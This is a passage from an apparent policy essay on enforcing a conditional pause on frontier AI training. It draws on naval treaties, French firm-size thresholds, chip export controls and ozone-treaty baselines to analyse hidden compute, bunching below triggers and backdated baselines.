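How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Four of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The cap is 10²⁴ operations in one treaty, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table is based on training at a third of that speed.

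| Ban on runs above | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations** | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |
| **10²⁵ operations** | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| **10²⁷ operations** | 1 year | 9.5 years | 95 years |

At the highest limit, a site small enough to escape notice is almost no threat, because it would need most of a decade to break the rule. A site of 100,000 could do it in a year, but inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. At either of the lower limits, a site at the edge of detection could break the rule within weeks, probably before anyone had finished investigating a tip-off.

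The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model is also likely to fall. Carlsmith starts from an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in about four and a half. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt, which would let a 10-megawatt site hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents after two years instead of 10,000. Satellites that detect heat would then miss more computing, while a dangerous model would need less of it. A pause that also slowed research into better methods and chips would slow both trends.

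Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether detection is technically possible. They leave out legal and political obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other, and what should happen after inspectors find something.

### Japan's hidden battleships

Governments in the 1930s had a rule for dealing with a rival whose warship building they couldn't see. The 1922 Washington naval treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Japan also walked out of talks on a successor in January 1936, so it wasn't bound by the treaty that Britain, the United States and France signed in London that March. The new treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and required each signatory to tell the others the size and guns of any new warship at least four months before laying its keel.

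The signatories had protected themselves in two ways. The 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. An "escalator clause" also let them exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did so first. Japan publicly refused the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose, and no spying was needed to establish the refusal.

The tonnage limit was harder to check. On 4 November 1937 Japan laid the keel of *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, and kept her size secret. By early 1938 the other navies had heard repeated reports that Japan was building ships above the limit but couldn't confirm them.

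On 5 February 1938 the United States, Britain and France each sent Japan a note asking it to assure them by 20 February that it would not build beyond the treaty's limits before 1943 without telling them. Otherwise, they would assume the reports were true. Japan refused on 12 February, arguing that exchanging information would do nothing for disarmament unless the powers also limited how many ships each could have. At the end of March the United States and Britain invoked the escalator clause, and on 30 June the three signatories raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

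They were right that Japan had passed 35,000 tons, but they greatly underestimated by how much. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the Americans confirmed the calibre of her guns only after Japan surrendered in 1945. Japan kept its rivals from suspecting an oversized ship for a few months at most, but hid how powerful she was for nearly eight years. Rumours and a refusal to answer can be evidence that someone has crossed a line, but measuring how far they have gone usually takes an inspection.

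The powers had time to respond slowly because a battleship takes years to build. They agreed on a new limit almost five months after asking their question, when *Yamato* was still more than three years from service. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months of 2026. The members of an AI pact that followed the 1938 timetable would often agree on their response after the model in question was in use.

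Treating silence as an admission is still a useful rule because the other parties don't have to prove what they can't see. It can lead to a wrong conclusion if a country refuses to answer for some other reason, such as protecting trade secrets. In 1938, some American naval officers may also have welcomed a reason to build bigger ships, and the response loosened the limit for everyone who had kept it. In an AI pause, a similar escalator clause would let every participant resume work because one outsider had refused to answer a question.

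## Why would developers stop just below the trigger?

A company that stops just short of the trigger breaks no rule, so unlike a company that hides its progress, it needs no secrecy and doesn't risk getting caught. How many companies would do this depends mainly on how the burden takes effect once they cross the trigger.

### What a cliff does

Most proposed pauses contain a cliff, meaning that the full burden arrives at once when a developer crosses the line. Suppose the line is a limit on training compute, and exceeding it by any amount leads to a pause that costs the developer 100 million dollars. Each 1 per cent of compute beyond the line is worth 2 million dollars, because a bigger run makes a better model. A developer that went 20 per cent over would gain 40 million dollars and lose 100 million, so it stops at the line. The gain matches the loss only at 50 per cent over. Developers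 that planned to exceed the line by less than that stop at it, while those with bigger plans go ahead and accept the pause.

The burden could instead rise gradually, with a developer pausing for one day for each 1 per cent it goes over the trigger. The 100-day pause cost 100 million dollars, so each day would cost 1 million.

| Planned excess | Value of the excess | With the cliff | With the gradual burden |
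|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $20 million | Stops at the line | Pauses 10 days, gains $10 million |
| **40%** | $80 million | Stops at the line | Pauses 40 days, gains $40 million |
| **60%** | $120 million | Pauses 100 days, gains $20 million | Pauses 60 days, gains $60 million |
| **150%** | $300 million | Pauses 100 days, gains $200 million | Pauses 150 days, gains $150 million |

The gradual burden gives developers no reason to stop exactly at the line, but it also deters none of them from crossing it, and a ten-day pause may be far too short to study a dangerous model. The cliff deters small overshoots but not the largest, because a developer that has accepted the pause faces no added cost for going further. A harsher pause would also deter some of the larger overshoots. If it cost 400 million dollars, for example, developers would stop at the line unless they wanted to triple it.

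Economists call a cliff a notch and a gradual change a kink. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) reviews research that uses both to study how people and firms respond to incentives. A notch produces a crowd just below it and a hole just above, and *Behavioral Responses to Notches* uses both to estimate how strongly taxpayers react. In the example, the hole runs from the line to 50 per cent above it.

Many people don't react to a notch. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) used 40 years of British tax thresholds and found that fewer than a quarter of employees bunched below a notch, even where earning less would have left them with more money to spend and more free time. Most employees can't fine-tune their pay. Company owner-managers and the self-employed have more control over theirs and, unlike employees, they bunched at kinks. An AI developer resembles the owner-manager, since it chooses the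 size of a training run in advance and can end the run at any time.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-measured case outside AI comes from French employment law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, which represents staff, with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and take on several other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on some 200,000 manufacturers. Far more firms had 49 employees than had 50. Firms with 49 were also more likely to keep the same number for two years running, with 12 per cent doing so against 4 per cent of those with 47.

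In most countries the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line if both axes of the chart are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50. There is a bulge just below, a trough up to about 58 employees, and then a second line that runs parallel to the first but lower. Garicano and colleagues worked out the cost of the rules from the size of that drop:

$$\tau = T^{-\frac{1-\theta}{\beta-1}}$$

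Here τ − 1 is the extra cost of each worker as a share of the wage. T is the number of firms at each size on the lower line, as a share of the number the upper line predicts. θ describes how quickly output grows as a firm adds staff, and β is the steepness of the lines. With θ at 0.8 and β at about 1.8, Garicano and colleagues put the extra cost at 2.3 per cent, which corresponds to about 9 per cent fewer firms at each size above the trough. This estimate depends heavily on θ, which they took from earlier research. The extra cost is 5.9 per cent if θ is 0.5, and 0.7 per cent if θ is 0.9.

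By their estimate, hiring the fiftieth worker added only about a fifth of one average salary to a firm's costs, and the burden rose gradually from there. That was still enough to deter firms from employing 50 to 58 people, because a firm loses little profit by employing slightly fewer people than it would like. Developers probably also lose little by using slightly less compute than they would like, since the last few per cent may barely improve the model. If so, the 2 million dollars in the example is too high for small overshoots, and more developers would stop at the line than the table suggests.

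Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost 3.4 per cent of GDP in total, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Almost all of the 1.3 per cent is the cost of complying, which they count as waste. The output lost because workers were in the wrong firms is only 0.02 per cent. An earlier version of the study estimated losses of less than 1 per cent with flexible wages and more than 5 per cent with rigid ones, so the total is much less certain than the spike at 49.

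Even the spike may come from firms under-reporting their staff, since the tax records contain the headcount that each firm declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the headcount from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and the spike disappeared. At the threshold, the share of firms declaring fewer staff than their payroll showed rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one and firms with 51 to leave out two, so both declared 49. Under-reporting also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share that had a council rose from around 25 to 60 per cent once the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the real headcount did.

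Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much, because penalties were heavy and there were 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also found that firms near the threshold invested more per worker and worked longer hours, which they took as signs of a real response. But understating headcount makes investment per worker look higher, and according to Askenazy and colleagues, a false headcount on the tax form brought no tax penalty. Askenazy and colleagues' explanation of the spike is more convincing, because honest errors would not have landed so regularly on 49.

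If AI companies report a cluster of training runs just under a legal limit, the reports alone will not show whether the companies stopped there or crossed the limit and lied.

### Chips designed to fit the limit

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a case much closer to AI development. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so the bandwidth limit was meant to matter as much as the performance limit.

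The controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both performance and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could keep the performance and slow the connection. Export Compliance Daily reported that Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the controls, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company designed its chips for China around the interconnect limit. Nvidia could then keep selling in China, though with a somewhat worse product.

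BIS closed the gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. It dropped the test for interconnect speed and required a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its performance was high enough relative to its size. This second test, of performance density, was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. BIS said it wanted to "preempt future workarounds", and it required exporters to notify it before shipping certain chips that fell just below the new limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much less powerful chip for the Chinese market.

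Buyers can also stock up before a tighter rule arrives. In August 2023, the press reported that China's biggest internet companies had placed about 5 billion dollars of new orders for Nvidia chips, and linked the rush to fear of further controls. Some of those orders would have come anyway, because demand for AI chips was soaring everywhere that year. But the October rule stopped further sales of the A800 and let buyers keep the ones already delivered. Landowners and weapons laboratories also rushed to act before rules that would not undo what they had already done.

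Since then the United States has raised the limit as well as lowered it. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, and began judging applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China, where Beijing has been restricting imports to favour domestic chips.

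The latest revision deals with renting. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in a data centre abroad. The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

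This is another cliff, and the easiest response is to rent out 700 chips instead of 800. BIS anticipated one version of this by counting linked data centres as one if they share computing or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at each. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them, but at the training speeds used earlier, 700 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks.

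The new rule leaves little opportunity for a rush, because it took effect three days after its release. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later uses them to give Chinese customers more than the permitted amount of computing power, which makes stockpiling chips less useful. Operators already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

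In four years BIS has moved from limiting interconnect speed to limiting density and then rented capacity, each time because buyers or sellers had found something valuable that the existing limit did not cover. The controls still had some effect, since the chips Nvidia designed for China were worse than the ones it couldn't sell there. Smuggling has also undermined them. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in the Indian Express, describes research that found signs that Chinese models were trained on banned Blackwell chips. The A800 shows how quickly a capable company will design a chip to fall just below a threshold, and the regulator took a year to respond.

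### Do AI models cluster below the legal lines?

Two laws already impose duties on developers based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue together in the previous year.

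No published study seems to have found models clustering below either line, or to have looked for this properly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, the European line, and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. They expect between 103 and 306 models above the European line by the end of 2028. Many developers are evidently willing to cross it, but the European duties began only in August 2025, so earlier crossings don't show how developers respond to those duties.

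humanxai (2026), a small blog, advises companies that adapt existing models to set a hard compute budget below the regulatory threshold, though this isn't evidence that companies do so. The threshold matters to them because a company that modifies someone else's model can take on a developer's duties if it uses enough compute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the threshold for the strictest duties is a third of 10²⁵ operations, and the EU's AI Office assumed that nobody had yet modified a model on that scale.

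Developers rarely publish their training compute, which is the main obstacle to an answer. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial models have no published figure, and had to use other people's estimates, such as 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. Such estimates are too rough to detect clustering, which requires telling a run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations from one of 1.05 × 10²⁵, a difference of about a tenth. There are also very few models. The French researchers had data on 200,000 manufacturers, whereas 30 models spread over a wide range of sizes might include only one or two near the line by chance, and finding a few more there would prove little.

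If developers did publish their figures, the French case is a reason to want a second source. For rented chips, the cloud company's records could serve as that source, as the payroll records did. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that cloud companies bill by the hour, so they can easily work out how many operations a customer has used. It proposes that they identify customers who are approaching a threshold. A developer that trains on its own chips has no such outside record.

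A lack of clustering under these laws would also be weak evidence about a pause, because neither law stops anyone from training a model. If the duties cost a developer 5 million dollars, then in the earlier example only developers who planned to exceed the line by less than 2.5 per cent would stop below it, whereas under the pause those who planned to exceed it by less than 50 per cent would do so. Europe's line is less firm, too. The Commission can place a model below it in the systemic-risk category, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a developer above it can submit evidence that its model doesn't belong there. Stopping at exactly 10²⁵ therefore gives a developer less certainty.

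### Waiting at the line

A developer that stops just below the trigger keeps its engineers, computers and customers, and can use the time to prepare to cross it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and Alder has trained a model at 95 per cent of that. With 100,000 H100s, Alder would need about 23 months for a run twice as large as the limit allows. If it buys another 300,000 while staying below the limit, the same run would take less than six months. Alder would have cut what arms controllers call the breakout time by three quarters without breaking a rule.

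Alder's models can also improve in the meantime. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better training methods and new model designs as ways to make a model more capable without more compute. Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a model that complies with the limit in the second year could be more dangerous than one that would have broken it in the first.

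Stopping short also lets a developer skip the work that makes a pause useful. If its model narrowly passes the test, the developer doesn't have to study the model or add safeguards, which Alaga and Schuett would require after a failure. If every leading company did the same under a shared trigger, the pause would never begin, and the public could mistake its absence for evidence that nobody was close to danger.

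There is a good case that stopping just below the trigger is ordinary compliance. A developer that plans a run 40 per cent over the limit and then cuts it to fit has built a smaller model because of the rule, which is what a limit is meant to achieve. Nvidia sold what the 2022 rule allowed it to sell, and if officials also wanted to keep the A800 out of China, they had to write that into the rule. Treating compliance as evasion would also discourage developers from signing up, since they would no longer know what they had to do to comply. On this view, the best outcome of a conditional pause is that every developer stays below the trigger and the pause never happens.

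That argument is right if the trigger measures the danger itself and leaves some margin. It is weaker if the trigger is only a proxy for danger, as training compute is, because a developer can stay below it while the risk grows in ways it doesn't measure. The argument also leaves out what developers do after they stop. Stopping at 95 per cent of the trigger level makes a later crossing safer if the developer uses the time to work on safeguards, but only quicker if it uses the time to buy chips for the next jump.

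An inspector could often tell these two apart, but only by watching companies that haven't broken any rule. *Keep the Future Human* proposes to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ operations and have American companies register every run above 10²⁵, a hundredth of the limit. BIS did something similar on a smaller scale when it asked for notice of chips just under its threshold. Registration wouldn't prevent a developer from exceeding the limit, but a run of 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations would appear in the records, as would any larger run its developer honestly registered.

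## Does backdating the baseline remove the reason to sprint?

Registration lets inspectors know who is near the line, but a company still keeps what it gained by hurrying before the rule took effect. The most direct remedy is a backdated baseline, which measures the limit from a date before governments announced or agreed it. Suppose Alder and Birch sign in March and freeze in September, but each may keep only the models it had on 1 January and must give up any it built later. A lab that believes it will have to give up those models has nothing to gain from a sprint.

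### How likely must the undoing be?

In the payoff table, a lone sprinter earned 12 points from its lead and lost 6 by sprinting. Let p be the probability that inspectors find the extra progress and make the lab undo it. Sprinting then pays only if

$$(1-p)\times 12 > 6$$

so p has to be above one half to deter a lab. The threshold is the same if Birch sprints too, because Alder's own sprint still improves its expected result by (1 − p) × 12 points and still loses it 6.

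A longer pause needs a higher p. Over two years the lead would earn 24 points, so p would have to exceed three quarters.

Alder estimates p by multiplying its estimates of three probabilities: that the negotiators will choose a past date, that inspectors will find what Alder built after that date, and that the government will then enforce the rule instead of making an exception. If each is 80 per cent, p is about 51 per cent, which is barely enough to deter a sprint. If each is 75 per cent, p drops to 42 per cent and Alder sprints.

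### Past and future baselines in one treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has used both kinds of baseline. It first covered CFCs. HCFCs replaced many of them as a less damaging stopgap, and HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, are now replacing HCFCs. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs to the treaty.

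| Limit | Year of agreement | Years that set the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs, developed countries** | 1987 | 1986 |
| **HFCs, most developed countries** | 2016 | 2011–2013 |
| **HCFCs, developing countries** | 2007 | 2009–2010 |
| **HFCs, China and most developing countries** | 2016 | 2020–2022 |

The baseline year for CFCs gave countries no chance to rush production. A report by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2009), which administers the treaty, quotes the article that requires each country to report its 1986 figures for the first group of chemicals, which includes the main CFCs. Delegates met in Montreal in September 1987, when it was too late to raise 1986 production.

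Developing countries had more time with HCFCs. According to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, the parties agreed on 22 September 2007 to speed up the phase-out, so a manufacturer had 15 months to prepare for the first year that would count toward the baseline. This was still an improvement on the earlier schedule, which would have frozen output at its 2015 level, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* shows.

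HCFC output rose, but it is hard to attribute the rise to the baseline. Developing countries were already using more of these chemicals by 2006, before anyone had chosen 2009 and 2010 as the baseline years. *Repurposing of F-gases* reports that world production of the most common one, HCFC-22, rose from 65,000 tonnes in 1990 to 947,000 in 2017, partly because factories are still allowed to use it as an ingredient for plastics. If countries had inflated their baselines, use should have peaked in 2009–2010 and then dropped. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the peak for another of the chemicals, HCFC-141b, at 2011–2012 in developing countries, when extra use no longer raised the baseline. A late rush before the 2013 freeze might explain that peak, but so might ordinary growth.

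Critics at the time blamed carbon credits instead. Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and factories could earn credits by destroying it. The campaign group EIA UK (2007) wanted governments to remove what it called perverse incentives to make more HCFC-22 for the credits. Credits can't be the full explanation either, since Carbon Market Watch's *Digression* (2010) reports that about 57 per cent of 2007 production came from outside the credit projects.

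### Three years of selling at a loss

The HFC baseline is a much clearer case. After October 2016, Chinese manufacturers knew that their output in 2020, 2021 and 2022 would help set the national limit. They also expected the government to divide that limit into quotas based on each company's own sales. Producers had already seen prices rise when quotas came in for HCFCs. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) says some producers sped up the construction of HFC plants to have them ready before the counted years. In 2019 the industry added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, an HFC used mostly in air conditioners.

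The producers then sold at a loss. Securities Times' *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, a January 2023 report on the end of the contest for quotas, puts the price of R32 at 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and the production cost at about 18,000. In 2020 Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46 per cent more HFCs than the year before at prices 32 per cent lower, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. A manager said the company had sacrificed profit to prepare for the allocation and would end up with the largest quota whatever the final rules were.

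A rival, Yonghe, had stopped making R32 a month or two before the end of the period because it had probably sold enough to secure its quota. A third company, Sanmei, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. These remarks closely fit the payoff table, since the companies accepted losses to improve their position while sales counted towards quotas and planned to stop afterwards.

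China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment gave the same explanation in a note on its draft quota plan for 2024, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*. It wrote that producers had kept supplies ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. To avoid a worse glut, the ministry held back part of the total allowance that year. The quotas did prove valuable, as HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, China's household appliance association.

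Some of the evidence has other explanations. Juhua also blamed the pandemic for three years of weak demand, which would have lowered prices without any contest. But weak demand doesn't explain why one company sold nearly 50% more while prices fell by a third. Some of the growth also met real demand. The ministry reports that controlled uses of HFC-23 grew from 1,180 to 2,000 tonnes between 2020 and 2022 because chip factories needed more of it. The evidence consists of company statements, prices and an official's account, without a comparison group like the one in the woodpecker studies. Because much of the competition was over shares, one company's extra sales may have replaced a rival's, so Juhua's figures don't show how much total output rose.

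China's HFC limit is loose. EIA UK's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* puts the country's HFC use in 2023 at 769 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, 85 per cent of its cap, and attributes this to the treaty's baseline formula. Even after the first cut, of 10 per cent in 2029, China could use 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. Raising HFC output or use in the baseline years can explain only part of that room, because the formula also adds 65 per cent of a country's old HCFC baseline. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2024) includes this addition in China's limits of 904 million tonnes for use and 1.85 billion for production. For developing countries, the HCFC baseline is the average of 2009 and 2010, so HCFCs made in those years raised both the HCFC and HFC limits.

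Global HFC emissions don't show a surge in the first years after the agreement. NOAA (2022), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, found that emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20 per cent below earlier projections. But the years that count toward the baseline hadn't begun by then, and the gas in a new air conditioner may take years to leak out.

### Forest cut-off dates

A cut-off date for forest clearing works like a baseline, because anyone who clears land after it loses something. The European Union's deforestation law bars companies from selling soy, beef, palm oil and several other products in the EU if they come from land cleared after 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the law on 17 November 2021, more than ten months after the cut-off.

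According to IEEP's *The new EU deforestation free legislation under the looking glass* (2022), the Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted the cutoff date to be one year later, and the final date was a compromise between the Council and the European Parliament. Under the Council's version, a landowner who read the proposal on the day it came out would have had 44 days to clear forest without penalty. IEEP, an environmental policy institute, counts even the final date among the law's missed opportunities.

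Unlike the refrigerant case, the law shows that a past date can keep delays from rewarding a sprint. The EU has repeatedly put off applying the law, most recently to 30 December 2026, with six more months for small businesses, according to the Council of the EU. A guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) confirms that the cut-off didn't move. A farmer who cleared land during the delay therefore gained no right to sell crops from that land in Europe. With a future baseline, each postponement would have given farmers another year to clear land.

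The cut-off only matters to an owner who expects to get caught and who wants to sell to Europe. Importers must supply the coordinates of every plot, and how thoroughly authorities check depends on the country's risk category, according to Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank. Only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia are in the highest category. The law doesn't apply yet, so nobody can say how much clearing the date has prevented.

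Brazil's Forest Code of May 2012 used a past date to forgive people, with an amnesty for certain kinds of illegal clearing before 22 July 2008. Wallmann (2020), in *A Fresh Start?*, describes the code as a compromise between the government's parties and politicians who represented farmers, in which the state got better monitoring of private land and landowners got looser conservation duties. The bill that Congress passed went further and would have waived fines and replanting duties for owners who had illegally cleared riverbanks before July 2008, but President Dilma Rousseff vetoed critical parts of it (CIFOR, *Amid Brazil Forest Code controversy, will Presidential vetoes benefit forests?*, 2012).

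On paper this was a backdated baseline too, because clearing in 2010 earned no pardon in 2012. But the owners it pardoned had broken an existing law, so others could reasonably wonder whether the next revision would pardon them as well. Critics warned of this. West and Fearnside report that Amazon deforestation fell by about 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012 and then began to rise. The timing fits the warning but doesn't prove that anyone was counting on another pardon. Many owners in the eastern Amazon registered their land as the new law required and kept clearing it, which could equally mean that they saw little to gain from obeying. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare owners who gained from the amnesty with similar owners who didn't.

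An AI company could make the same bet. If Alder trained a model after the baseline and a million businesses came to depend on it, a government might well let Alder keep it, as the powers at Washington let Japan keep *Mutsu*.

### What could an AI pause take back?

A backdated rule is easiest to apply to finished models. It could make Alder delete or stop running every model it trained after the baseline, and any smaller models it trained on their outputs. Training runs under way are only a little harder. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so Alder could go back to the last copy from before the baseline and discard the later ones.

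A rule can backdate compute without requiring any deletion. If Alder used 3 × 10²⁶ operations after the baseline, the rule could subtract them from whatever Alder may use once work resumes. Alder couldn't restore the allowance by hiding a copy of the model.

Alder's engineers would still keep the methods and experience they had gained, which raises the break-even probability. Suppose a share s of the sprinter's 12 points comes from these lessons. Backdating then deters the sprint only if

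$$p\,(1-s) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a quarter of the value is in lessons, p has to exceed two thirds, instead of one half, for sprinting to lose money. If the share is 40 per cent, p has to exceed 83 per cent. If it is half or more, sprinting never loses money, even if inspectors catch every sprinter. The share is probably smaller for a lab that sprints by buying more chips than for one that tries out new methods, so a backdated baseline should deter the first kind of sprint better.

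### Law, records and the labs that held back

Retroactive rules meet justified legal resistance, since people can't obey a rule that doesn't exist yet. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was legal at the time. The European forest law avoids the problem by regulating later conduct. Once the law applies, it bars the sale of what grows on land cleared in 2021, but it doesn't fine the farmer for the clearing. An AI law could likewise forbid running a model trained after the baseline and leave the training itself unpunished. Alder might still sue for compensation for a model it could no longer use, and if a judge suspended the rule during a year-long case, Alder would keep its lead for much of the pause.

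It also helps to choose a date that people had been warned about. IISD notes that the EU's cut-off matches a target in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments had adopted in 2015. For AI, a natural choice would be the day a government first said publicly that it was considering a pause. Anything Alder did before that day to prepare for a limit it guessed was coming would still count.

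A past baseline also depends on accurate records. China's ministry had outside inspectors check three years of data from every HFC producer in the country before setting its baseline. Countries still ask to change their figures afterwards. A UNEP Ozone Secretariat document mentions ten requests to revise HFC baseline data at one meeting of the treaty's compliance committee, which recommended approving seven. Such requests may be honest corrections, but a country that revises its baseline upward also raises its own limit.

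Since outsiders can't easily tell when a lab finished a model, one answer is to make Alder prove the date, as importers must prove where their soy grew. On the baseline date, each lab could file a digital fingerprint of every model it had. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors would treat any model without a fingerprint as built after the baseline date. The government would have to announce this publicly by that date, so the approach suits a government that is still deciding whether to pause and wants the option of backdating the baseline.

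Backdating can also penalize companies that hold back. If a pause took 1 January 2027 as its baseline, a rival that had trained a model in November 2026 would keep it, while Anthropic would have to give up a model it had waited until January to train. A company that expects a backdated pause but doesn't know the date therefore has a reason never to fall behind, which amounts to a slower sprint. This motive is weaker if leads wear off quickly, as it was when the start date of the freeze was unpredictable.

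### Freezing in place or letting laggards catch up

A freeze at past positions favours whoever led on the chosen day. Developing countries wanted later dates under the Montreal Protocol because a country that made hardly any HFCs in 2011 would have had almost no right to make them later. The later dates gave them room to grow, but one harmful result was a price war over HFC quotas.

A catch-up rule gives laggards that room directly. It lets every lab rise to the level the leader had reached on the baseline date, rather than holding each lab at its own level, and forbids anyone to go higher. If the baseline lies in the future, this removes most of the value of a lead. Suppose Alder sprints and starts the pause 3 units ahead, and Birch closes 1 unit a month. The lead is gone after three months and averages 1.5 units until then. At a third of a point per unit per month, it earns Alder 1.5 points,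 far less than the 6 it lost by sprinting. Alder would break even only if Birch took a full year to catch up. The rule reduces the value of sprinting in this way even if no inspector detects the sprint.

But a future baseline date lets the ceiling rise. If Alder sprints anyway, everyone's ceiling is 9 units instead of 6. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula for profits, both firms earn more when both advance equally, so labs could still want the ceiling to be as high as possible when it is fixed.

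A past baseline date keeps the ceiling down, but it also lets Birch catch up only to that old ceiling. If inspectors miss the progress Alder made after that date, Birch can't legally close the gap, and Alder keeps its hidden lead for the whole pause, as it would if every lab were frozen in place.

| Rule | Lone sprinter's net result over a 12-month pause | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeze in place, future date** | +6 | Each lab's own level, up to 9 |
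| **Freeze in place, past date** | 6 − 12p | Each lab's own past level |
| **Catch-up, future date** | −4.5 | The leader's level, up to 9 |
| **Catch-up, past date** | 6 − 12p | The leader's past level |

With a past baseline date, a catch-up rule does not further deter a secret sprint, but it does help get Birch to sign. If Alder was 3 units ahead on the baseline date, Birch loses 12 points in a year frozen in place and 1.5 under a catch-up rule. The rule also gives Birch less reason to hurry or cheat during negotiations. Alder gives up 10.5 points under the rule and may refuse it. If Birch is Chinese and Alder American, Alder's government may refuse too.

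Catch-up also makes inspection harder. When every lab is frozen in place, any large training run breaks the rule. If Birch may train up to the ceiling, inspectors have to tell a permitted run from one that will exceed it, and p falls. A drop in p from 60 to 45 per cent would turn a sprint from a loss of 1.2 points into a gain of 0.6. Catch-up also puts more labs at the ceiling, so thieves have more places to steal a model from.

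Alder could avoid some of this by renting its baseline model to Birch throughout the pause. Birch could then serve its customers without training anything, and inspectors could keep treating every large run as a violation. Two American companies might agree on a price under government pressure, but a similar deal between Washington and Beijing is much harder to imagine.

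## Are compute triggers harder to game than capability triggers?

The payoff table gave Alder's and Birch's progress in units of capability, which no one can measure directly. Whether the baseline lies in the past or the future, the people who write a pause rule have to choose something measurable to stand in for how dangerous a model is. The two main candidates are training compute and the results of capability evaluations.

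### Before training or after it

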